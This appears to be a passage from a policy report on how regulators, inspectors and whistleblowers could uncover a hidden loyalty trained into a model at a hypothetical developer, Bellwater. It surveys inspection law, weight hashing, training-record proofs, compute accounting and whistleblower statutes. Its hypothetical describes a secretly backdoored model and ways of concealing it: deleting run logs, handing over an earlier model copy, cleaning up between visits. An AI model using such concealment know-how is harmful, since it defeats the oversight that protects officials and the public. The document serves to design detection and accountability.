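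The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power over very large online platforms, and the Commission's inspectors can demand explanations of a platform's algorithms. This power could cover a model built into a platform, as Grok is on X, but not most frontier developers. The Commission has mainly used written requests under the Act.

Criminal investigators have their own powers of entry. In February 2026, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris in an investigation that covered its recommendation algorithm and Grok.

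### Inspections and the US Constitution

No American law on frontier AI allows officials to inspect a developer without notice. Police and federal agents can enter with a search warrant, but a judge will issue one only if there is probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is there. Establishing probable cause at Bellwater would almost certainly require a witness.

Congress or a state could give regulators a separate power to inspect, within the limits of the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a business owner turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But it held that the agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it had chosen the business under a general, neutral plan, and that a judge could issue the warrant without telling the company.

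Officials need no warrant in a "closely regulated" industry. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, set three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to the regulatory scheme.
- The statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court refused to add hotels to this category, saying it had only ever accepted four industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It struck down a city rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The court added that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing.

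Frontier AI would probably not count as closely regulated either, since the first state law on it took effect only in January 2026. A statute that relied on warrants would be much safer. It could subject every frontier developer to inspection and have the agency choose dates at random. It would need to list the records and systems that inspectors may examine, and let a judge approve each visit in private. The company would still get no advance notice, and the judge could reject a visit meant as political retaliation. Following *Patel*, the statute could also let inspectors freeze logs and saved models while a company challenged the search.

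The government could also get developers' consent to inspections by making it a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. Bellwater could avoid inspection by giving up those sales, but that would work against its leadership's aim in planting the loyalty, which was to influence officials.

### Three inspection systems in use

| System | Notice | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | None; staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived | Go wherever regular plant employees can go, watch work, read records and talk to staff |
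| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that widens its access | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and apply seals |
| Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country; access to the site up to 108 hours after it arrives | Interview staff, examine records and take samples, while the host may cover sensitive items |

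The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Plants must give them office space, and access is a condition of the plant's license, so the operator can't send them away. Inspectors still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of steel. The leak had been developing for years with inspectors on site, but they didn't recognize the warning signs and took reassurance from the company's documents. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the NRC about the condition of the reactor.

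The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the danger of checking only what a country declares. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center, where Iraq was hiding part of a weapons program in buildings they did not inspect. The discovery of that program after the 1991 Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol. In 2003, Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop for months while it renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match what Iran had declared.

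Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of another member, but none has publicly done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused country might respond with a request of its own. A power that officials are reluctant to use may deter very little, which is a reason to make AI inspections routine.

### What carries over to AI

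A company can delete a file of model weights with one command or copy it to another country within hours, whereas uranium leaves particles behind. Even two hours' notice would be too much for weights and training records, so the NRC's rule is the best one to follow for these. Inspectors would also have to act quickly once inside. They would have engineers turn off automatic deletion, block changes to the logs and make a protected copy, rather than tape a door shut.

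Digital records can be hard to erase completely, somewhat like traces of uranium. If Bellwater's leaders deleted the run log, other traces of the run might remain in backups, in the software that assigns jobs to chips, or on the laptop of someone who had copied an error message. Inspectors who visit only the systems on the company's list could repeat the IAEA's mistake at Tuwaitha, because the restricted dataset isn't on that list.

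Computing clusters are much easier to inspect at short notice. A company can't move tens of thousands of chips in a day, so the 24 hours' notice used by the IAEA would be short enough for inspectors to confirm that the chips exist. But the chips look the same whatever they are training. Many developers also rent computing power, so a law would have to cover the cloud company that owns the building. That company would usually have no motive to hide its customer's training run.

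The chemical weapons rules on covering sensitive items are also useful for AI inspections. An inspector who wants to know which runs changed a released model needs their dates, datasets and owners, but usually not the code that makes training efficient.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers among the ways countries could check one another's compliance. Most recent debate about AI inspection, however, has been about evaluators who work inside a company for long periods.

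### Evaluators inside companies

METR tried a limited version of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR used the access to assess the risk of misaligned behavior by AI agents the companies used internally.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. His November outline would require such evaluators by law.

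Anthropic acted on the idea first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

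The team's first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings.

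In September, SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and ties too close for an independent auditor. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research center that also hosted some of those employees.

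The objection about authority is the most serious one for hidden loyalties, because Bellwater's leaders could choose friendly evaluators and end the arrangement if the questions became uncomfortable. Employee-like access also depends on which employee's permissions the evaluator gets. Most of Bellwater's staff can't open the restricted dataset, so an evaluator with the same permissions couldn't either. Even so, an evaluator who spent months in the building might hear from the tester over lunch about the strange procurement answer, which no request for information would bring out.

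A law could solve the authority problem by having a regulator appoint and pay the evaluators, rotate them between companies, and give them the same permissions as the most senior engineers. But the law would not guarantee that anyone acts on their findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

The AI Act's power to copy data may well cover model weights, and every new person with access to weights is another target for spies. But inspectors rarely need to take weights away. They can examine a model on the company's machines, under the same security rules as its engineers, and leave a sealed copy there. Anthropic, for example, supplies METR's team with company equipment for its work. A suspected developer would also have to switch off logging of the inspectors' work, as the AI Office can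 already require during an evaluation.

Trade secrets are a stronger argument against publishing findings than against inspection itself. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. A government inspector could give the same evidence to a regulator in confidence, and the public would need only the conclusion. The public would have to place some trust in officials, who would know more than it does, but a hidden loyalty could still be discovered.

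Cost is a weaker objection, because so few companies train frontier models. Placing two resident inspectors at each of ten developers would take 20 people, though they would need high pay. The NRC charges the plants it regulates for most of its work, and the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision from a company that breaks the rules. Finding people with the right skills may be harder than funding them. In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

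### How much repeated visits help

One visit may easily miss a covert behavior, but repeated visits are more likely to detect it. If each visit has a probability *p* of finding a trace, and the visits are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* visits finds a trace is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 20% chance per visit, six visits give 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. It would take 14 visits to pass 95%.

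Visits are independent only if missing the trace once doesn't change the chance of finding it next time. They often aren't, because the same obstacle can hide the trace every time. Suppose the trace has an even chance of being somewhere inspectors are allowed to look. If it is, each visit has a 40% chance of finding it, and if not, the chance is zero. The average for a single visit is still 20%, but six visits now find the trace only about 48% of the time. More visits could never raise that above 50%.

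The company can also learn from each visit. Suppose Bellwater's leaders noticed what inspectors looked at and cleaned up afterwards, so that the chance of success started at 20% and halved with each visit. The chance that at least one of six visits would succeed would then be about 35%. Inspectors can learn too. A dataset name that means nothing to them on the first visit may stand out on the third, after a different employee has mentioned it.

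An agency can limit these problems by changing the team, the dates, the systems it examines and the staff it interviews on each visit. It can't do much about a trace it has no power to examine. Five more visits to Bellwater's sales office in Dublin would add almost nothing to the first, because the run log is in San Francisco.

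## Checking that what a developer hands over is complete and genuine

When a regulator demands information from a developer it suspects, the developer itself prepares the answer. Bellwater's leadership could hand over the copy of the model from before the late training run and the incomplete data inventory. To test such an answer, the regulator needs something the company can no longer change, such as evidence that other people hold or a record that the company locked before anyone asked for it.

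### Whether the model is the one in use

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If Bellwater had deposited its model's hash with a regulator on release day, an examiner could later check it against the hash of the file the company supplied. The comparison takes little computation, is practically never wrong, and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

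A hash identifies a file, though, and the examiner still has to check whether that file produces the answers customers receive. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment to a set of weights binds those weights, "not a marketing name". The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 lets the AI Office demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, so evaluators could check directly by computing the hash on the servers that answer customers. They could do the same for a model that only staff use, if the AI Act covers such models.

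Examiners who hold the weights can also check answers that customers have already received. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and the software adds random numbers to the scores, generated from a starting value called a seed, then picks the token with the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers, and compares each token in the answer with the one the copy would have picked. It records the gap between the two tokens' totals, which is zero when the tokens match.

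Chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest service produces some mismatches, but more than 98% of tokens agree. The examiner averages the scores and compares the result with honest runs. Within 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguished the proper model from one whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. These results are for models of 8 to 30 billion weights, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The smallest changes were hard to detect on the largest model when the examiner and the provider used different chips. The method adds no overhead for a provider that already records the seeds. Without seeds, the examiner can measure how unlikely each answer is under the model, but this takes roughly five to ten times as much text for some changes.

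This kind of check suits the Bellwater case because one set of weights answers everyone. Examiners could discover that they had the wrong copy by using ordinary conversations, without triggering the loyalty. Government customers could also supply their own saved conversations. Karvonen and colleagues did not test retrained versions of a model, but Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their method compares a service's answers with many answers from a local copy, and it detected substitutions, including harmfully retrained models, more reliably than earlier methods.

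Some checks work entirely from outside. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask obscure factual questions that a model answers the same way every time, including some it gets wrong. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a test with 16 commercial models and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model was genuine. Once the questions exist, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. They designed the method to check resellers against the developer's own service, and it flagged 7 of 28 reseller connections. It may be less useful for distinguishing two versions of one model, which probably know nearly the same facts.

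*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) offers a better tool for that purpose. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token. By requesting a single token repeatedly and averaging these figures, the researchers detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The AI Office could start such monitoring before it sent a request, and would then know if Bellwater altered the public model before the evaluation. It would not know what had changed, and developers update models for many innocent reasons.

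A company that won't hand over its weights could instead prove mathematically that an answer came from weights it had committed to earlier. Full proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, after 23 days of preparation. Lim and Yong reduce the time by proving only a sample of the calculation. For a model with 70 billion weights, they divided the work into 163 chunks and proved five in about 21 minutes. Checking took 46 seconds and required no access to the weights. The sample always includes the first and last chunks, so a single faulty chunk elsewhere has a 3 in 161 chance of being selected. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it.

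*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that samples whole answers. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and afterwards demands proofs for a few of the answers. If a provider deviates on a fraction *α* of requests and each proof has a probability *d* of exposing a deviation, the auditor needs log(0.05) / log(1 − *αd*) requests for a 95% chance of detection. With *α* at 10% and *d* at only 1%, that is about 3,000 requests, and the provider's service slows by about 1%. The researchers had in mind providers that deviate to cut costs, which gain little unless they deviate often.

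Special hardware is a faster alternative. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for government grant reviews in which the processor measures the weights and software as they load and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier then compares the result with approved hashes in a public log. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown from such hardware at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. A government agency could require this kind of hardware in its contract with Bellwater, but the company would have to set it up before the conversations took place.

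### Whether the training records are complete

Examiners who have confirmed that they have the right model still do not know how the company made it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) set out the standard form of this problem, called proof of training data. The developer supplies a transcript containing the data in order, the training settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then tests whether the training described in the transcript produces the final weights. Re-running all the training would settle this but cost as much as the original run, so most proposals re-run only part of it.

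*Training Witnesses*, by Liu and Sharma (2026), is one of the most developed. It works as follows:

1. Before training starts, the software records the initial weights and the exact program that will update them.
2. At every update, it records a hash of the data used and a compact sketch of the weights before and after. To make the sketch, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the result.
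3. It signs each record together with a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or alter a record without breaking the chain.
4. It picks about 1% of the updates at random, repeats them, and checks that the declared program and data give the recorded result.
5. Afterwards, a verifier checks that the chain is unbroken and leads from the initial weights to the model the company released. With the training data, the verifier can also check whether the company used a particular document.

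If 300 updates didn't match what the company declared, the software would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of repeating at least one of them. A run that was missing altogether would show up at the last step, because the recorded chain would end at different weights from those of the released model. At Bellwater, the chain would therefore have to include the late run and the hashes of its restricted data. The chain would not reveal the run's purpose, but examiners could demand the data and confirm that it was the same data the model was trained on.

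Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, on two chips, took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Frontier models are far larger and train on many thousands of chips, so these figures might not hold for them. The practical version also relies on the trainer being unable to forge the small program that signs the records. Proofs that cover every update without revealing the data would need less trust, but Liu and Sharma cite a time of just under a second per update for a model of only 10 million weights.

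Other systems store less. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer posts a hash of each batch of checkpoints to a shared ledger. A random number generated only after the hash is posted determines which segments the checker will re-run, and the trainer can delete the rest. *OVIG* (2026) also draws its sample only after the provider has committed to its evidence.

All of these systems have to run during training, but for models that already exist, examiners could use any checkpoints the company has kept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running parts of training in a data center that both sides trust, which could verify nearly every property of a run. At Bellwater, examiners could start from the copy saved before the late run and repeat only the declared training that followed. If the result differed from the released model by more than rounding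 errors could explain, the records would be incomplete. Late-stage training is short, so this might be affordable even for a regulator. The check depends on Bellwater having kept the earlier copy and on the Commission's disputed right to obtain it.

### Matching computing use with chip records

Training also uses computing power, which a supplier usually bills for. Compute accounting compares the total a developer used with what its declared work would require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if the declared work accounts for nearly all of the use, the developer can't have carried out a large undeclared run on those machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal to monitor training this way.

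*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a version that cloud companies could apply to each customer:

computing operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose Bellwater rented 20,000 chips for 150 days and ran each at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold for a frontier developer. The cloud company would check this total against the 72 million chip-hours it billed, and would report to the US export control agency or accredited auditors twice a year.

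Totals expose a large hidden run much more reliably than a small one. If Bellwater's late run used 500 chips for two days, it took 24,000 chip-hours, or one three-thousandth of the bill. Estimates of utilization are far too imprecise to reveal a run that small. Examiners would need the cloud company's allocation logs, which might list each job separately. They could then ask Bellwater to account for every job that had write access to the model's weights.

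Chips could eventually supply such records themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue a signed receipt for each workload, which would let a developer add up the receipts to account for the capacity of its data centers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead compares the electric current a chip draws with recordings of the declared workloads. This check worked when the recordings covered every declared workload but became unreliable when one was missing. The experiments measured individual chips. An alarm can also have an innocent cause, such as a mistake in the declaration.

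### Whether the documents are complete

No formula can show that a company has handed over every relevant email or problem report, so investigators use older methods, most of which work after the fact.

The simplest check is to request records of the same fact from several systems. Bellwater's data inventory, its log of training runs and its record of who opened which files should agree, but the restricted dataset appears in the training log and not in the inventory. Investigators can also look for gaps in numbered records. If the company's problem reports run from 1 to 9,000 and it supplies 8,990, they can ask about the other ten. They should also request closed reports, such as the tester's.

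People outside the company have less reason to protect it. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after two banks in the Philippines told its auditors that documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts there were false. For years, the auditors had relied on documents that came through the company and its trustee. For an AI developer, the cloud supplier or the contractor that wrote training examples could play the banks' role. A contractor's instructions may show which answers earned payment, which would nearly reveal the purpose of the training. Checking with outsiders would not help if Bellwater's four insiders had written the restricted dataset themselves.

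American investigators can subpoena suppliers directly. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act applies only to the provider, so the Commission would have to rely on a supplier to volunteer its records. The Commission could still ask Bellwater for the invoices and contracts, and for permission to confirm them with the supplier.

Sworn certification makes a named person accountable for the search. A company that responds to an FTC civil investigative demand for documents must include a sworn certificate, from someone who knows how the company gathered them, that it has produced everything the demand covers. The False Claims Act has a similar rule. Knowingly lying in such a certificate is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. EU procedure requires less. When a provider responds to preliminary findings, its evidence must be correct, complete and not misleading, and must come with written proof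 that the sender is authorized to act for the company, but the sender may know nothing about the facts.

At Bellwater, a certificate from the general counsel would be worthless, because the general counsel would honestly certify a false list. It would be better to require a certificate from each person who could start a training run on the released model. Two of the four insiders are senior engineers, and either might be less willing to swear to a false list than to stay silent while a lawyer sent it.

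Penalties for misleading answers work slowly, because someone has to discover the falsehood first. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. WhatsApp exposed that answer in 2016 by announcing that it would link the accounts. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million in 2017. A hidden loyalty might never come to light this way, so the AI Act's larger fines will deter Bellwater's leaders only if they expect someone to check.

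### The open letter and what to fix in advance

| Check | Does it work after the fact? | Does current law provide for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the weights with an earlier hash | Only if the company deposited the hash beforehand | No duty to deposit one |
| Computing the hash on the servers in use | Yes | The AI Office can demand access to the servers |
| Replaying customers' answers | Yes, with the weights; saved seeds make it more sensitive | The AI Office can demand the weights; no duty to save seeds |
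| Signed chain of training updates | No | No |
| Re-running training from checkpoints | Yes, if the company kept them and the data | No general duty to keep them |
| Compute accounting | Yes, from bills and allocation logs | The AI Act requires developers to document training compute, but not to match it with suppliers' records |
| Confirmation from suppliers | Yes | Yes under US subpoenas; not under Article 91 |
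| Sworn certificate of completeness | Yes | Yes for FTC and False Claims Act demands; not under Article 91 |

In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to close part of this gap. According to Uuk, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined their open letter to the European Council. In the letter, they argue that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results. They also call on the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

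Staffing is an obvious obstacle, since the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers were about to begin (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Compute use is probably easier to verify than evaluation results, because suppliers already keep the records. For evaluation results, theoretical work suggests that a small team could check the work of a much larger one. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove a claimed average score to an auditor. To detect an error of size *g*, the developer runs a number of tests proportional to 1/*g*², while the auditor runs a number proportional to 1/*g*. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 tests for the developer and 100 for the auditor, before constant factors.

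Verified evaluation results would help little in the Bellwater case, because the safety team reports its results honestly and none of its tests covers advice to officials about the company. A record of the released weights would be more useful, and the AI Office might not need a new law to get one. If it asked providers under Article 91 for a list of their training runs, it could also ask for the hash of each model version they had released, which would take them almost no effort to provide. If Bellwater later supplied the earlier copy as its current model, the copy's hash would not match the one recorded for the current model.

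## Legal protection for employees who report

Bellwater's data engineer saw a late training run that used a dataset missing from the company's inventory. The engineer suspects someone trained the model to favor the company, but can't prove it or name a law the company has broken. Telling an official would be risky, because in most of the United States a company can dismiss an employee for almost any reason that no law forbids.

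Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against an employee for making a report, whether by dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment. They rarely prevent retaliation, but they let the employee go to court or to an agency afterwards. The employee has a claim only if the law covers the employee, the subject of the report and the person or body that received it.

| Law | People covered | Subject of the report | Recipients | Belief needed | Main remedies |
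|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1107.1 | Frontier developers' staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause | Court orders, legal fees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of state or federal law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
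| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, broadly defined | Much the same as in New York | Government agencies, supervisors | Good-faith belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
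| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, and attempts to hide them | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; sometimes the press | Reasonable grounds | Vary by country |
| US law on federal contractors (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Contractors' and subcontractors' staff | Breaches of law related to a contract, abuse of authority, danger to public health or safety | Inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
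| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to serious danger; security lapses | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. Section 1107.1, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

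Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of legal violations. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research group LawAI explains that any employee is therefore protected when reporting that a developer has violated SB 53, because that breaks state law. Only "covered employees" under SB 53 are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

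It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if the only harm is a loss of property. LawAI therefore thinks "covered employee" could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, though a court might limit it to a few members of the safety team. Bellwater's tester probably qualifies if the job includes safety testing. The data engineer might qualify under the broad reading but could not be sure before making a report.

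Neither rule covers contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for safety. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Staff of an outside evaluation company could not make that argument against the developer.

Both rules require "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee can be mistaken and still have protection. LawAI considers this standard favorable to whistleblowers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that the law's threshold is too high, because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The two assessments are compatible, since LawAI's concerns how certain an employee must be and Luskin's concerns how severe the suspected danger must be.

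Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must offer, which is a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that section if they faced retaliation.

The rules on proof are more favorable to employees. Suppose Bellwater dismissed the tester for poor performance a month after a protected report. The tester would first have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. Bellwater would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to disprove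 the employer's stated reason.

A court can also order a developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge must consider whether refusing an order would discourage other employees from speaking up. But the civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a millionth of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion a year, so Bellwater would worry more about a lawsuit.

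Section 1107.1 mentions court orders and legal fees but not back pay or damages, and Luskin expects expensive disputes over what else employees can recover. LawAI is more confident than Luskin that employees could obtain damages, because the section preserves remedies under other laws. The section also lets companies require private arbitration.

One of those remedies comes from case law. California employees can sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy, and Luskin notes that they need not meet SB 53's thresholds to do so. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court let an inspector sue an aircraft parts maker. He said the company had fired him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The policy must rest on existing law, in that case federal aviation safety rules.

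The best course for Bellwater's data engineer would be to check whether the company has broken a commitment in its published safety framework. Covered status would not help much, because slanted policy advice is almost certainly not a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 requires Bellwater to follow its framework. If the framework requires the company to record every training dataset, the missing entry suggests that Bellwater isn't following it, and any employee can report that to the attorney general.

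The engineer would not have to cite the law in the report. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeals court let a prosecutor's retaliation claim proceed even though he had not told his superiors that the county was breaking a particular law. If the engineer later sued, their lawyers would still need to identify a law that the reported conduct could reasonably be thought to violate.

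The tester is in a harder position. A single one-sided answer might suggest that Bellwater misleads its customers, but it could also be an ordinary flaw in the model. A court would judge the tester's belief by what the tester knew, and the tester did not know about the missing dataset. If the two employees shared what they knew, each would have a stronger claim.

### How the California bill became narrower

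Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The governor's expert panel had also recommended covering contractors and other third parties. According to San Francisco Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted the new protections to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report.

The newspaper reported that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had made or agreed to the changes while bargaining with industry. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the law.

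Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the group took the labs' concern about trade secrets seriously. Wiener called the law a bold step because it protects reports of dangerous practices that break no law. The newspaper replied that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protect such reports and also cover contractors.

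Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors from these protections. SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, and doesn't expressly protect disclosure to the press. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model reveals no more to competitors than an employee does. The concern about unfair accusations is more reasonable, but the law already addresses it by requiring reasonable cause.

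Some of the criticism also goes too far. Any employee can report that a developer has ignored its framework or failed to publish a required report, even if nobody has been hurt, yet San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law protects reports made before harm occurs only if they predict a catastrophe. To report a predicted catastrophe, an employee needs reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale, which is difficult to establish for a new technology but well short of proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, overstated this requirement in telling the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

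### New York and Illinois

New York relies on its general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect AI employees who report safety concerns. The statute covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. They can report a practice they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike SB 53, the statute does not set a minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

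The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions apply when the danger is imminent and serious, when a supervisor already knows and won't act, or when the employee reasonably believes that an internal report would lead to evidence being destroyed. The last exception would matter in a case of hidden loyalty, because a report to the wrong manager could lead Bellwater's leaders to delete the training log.

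If the data engineer worked in a New York office, they could report a breach of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law, once it takes effect in January 2027. The rule on public danger would help less, because a model that favors Bellwater in a procurement decision threatens public money and honest government more clearly than it threatens anyone's health or safety. The engineer would have a stronger argument under that rule if the model were advising officials on safety rules for hospitals or power stations.

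Illinois has had similar protection since January 2025, when amendments to its Whistleblower Act took effect. The act covers good-faith reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers in any industry. An engineer there would have similar difficulty describing slanted advice as a danger, but once the duties in the state's frontier law begin, the engineer could report Bellwater for violating them.

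### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) to breaches of the Act. Until then, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the AI Office's reporting tool, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and suppliers' employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. California's section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee because a family member made a protected report, but SB 53's protections don't cover relatives. LawAI regards that omission as a serious deterrent in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

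The Directive's rules on what a person must believe when reporting favor the data engineer. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. Reasonable suspicions count as information. According to the preamble, people can deserve protection even without positive evidence, though rumors and hearsay are not enough. A breach can also include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording.

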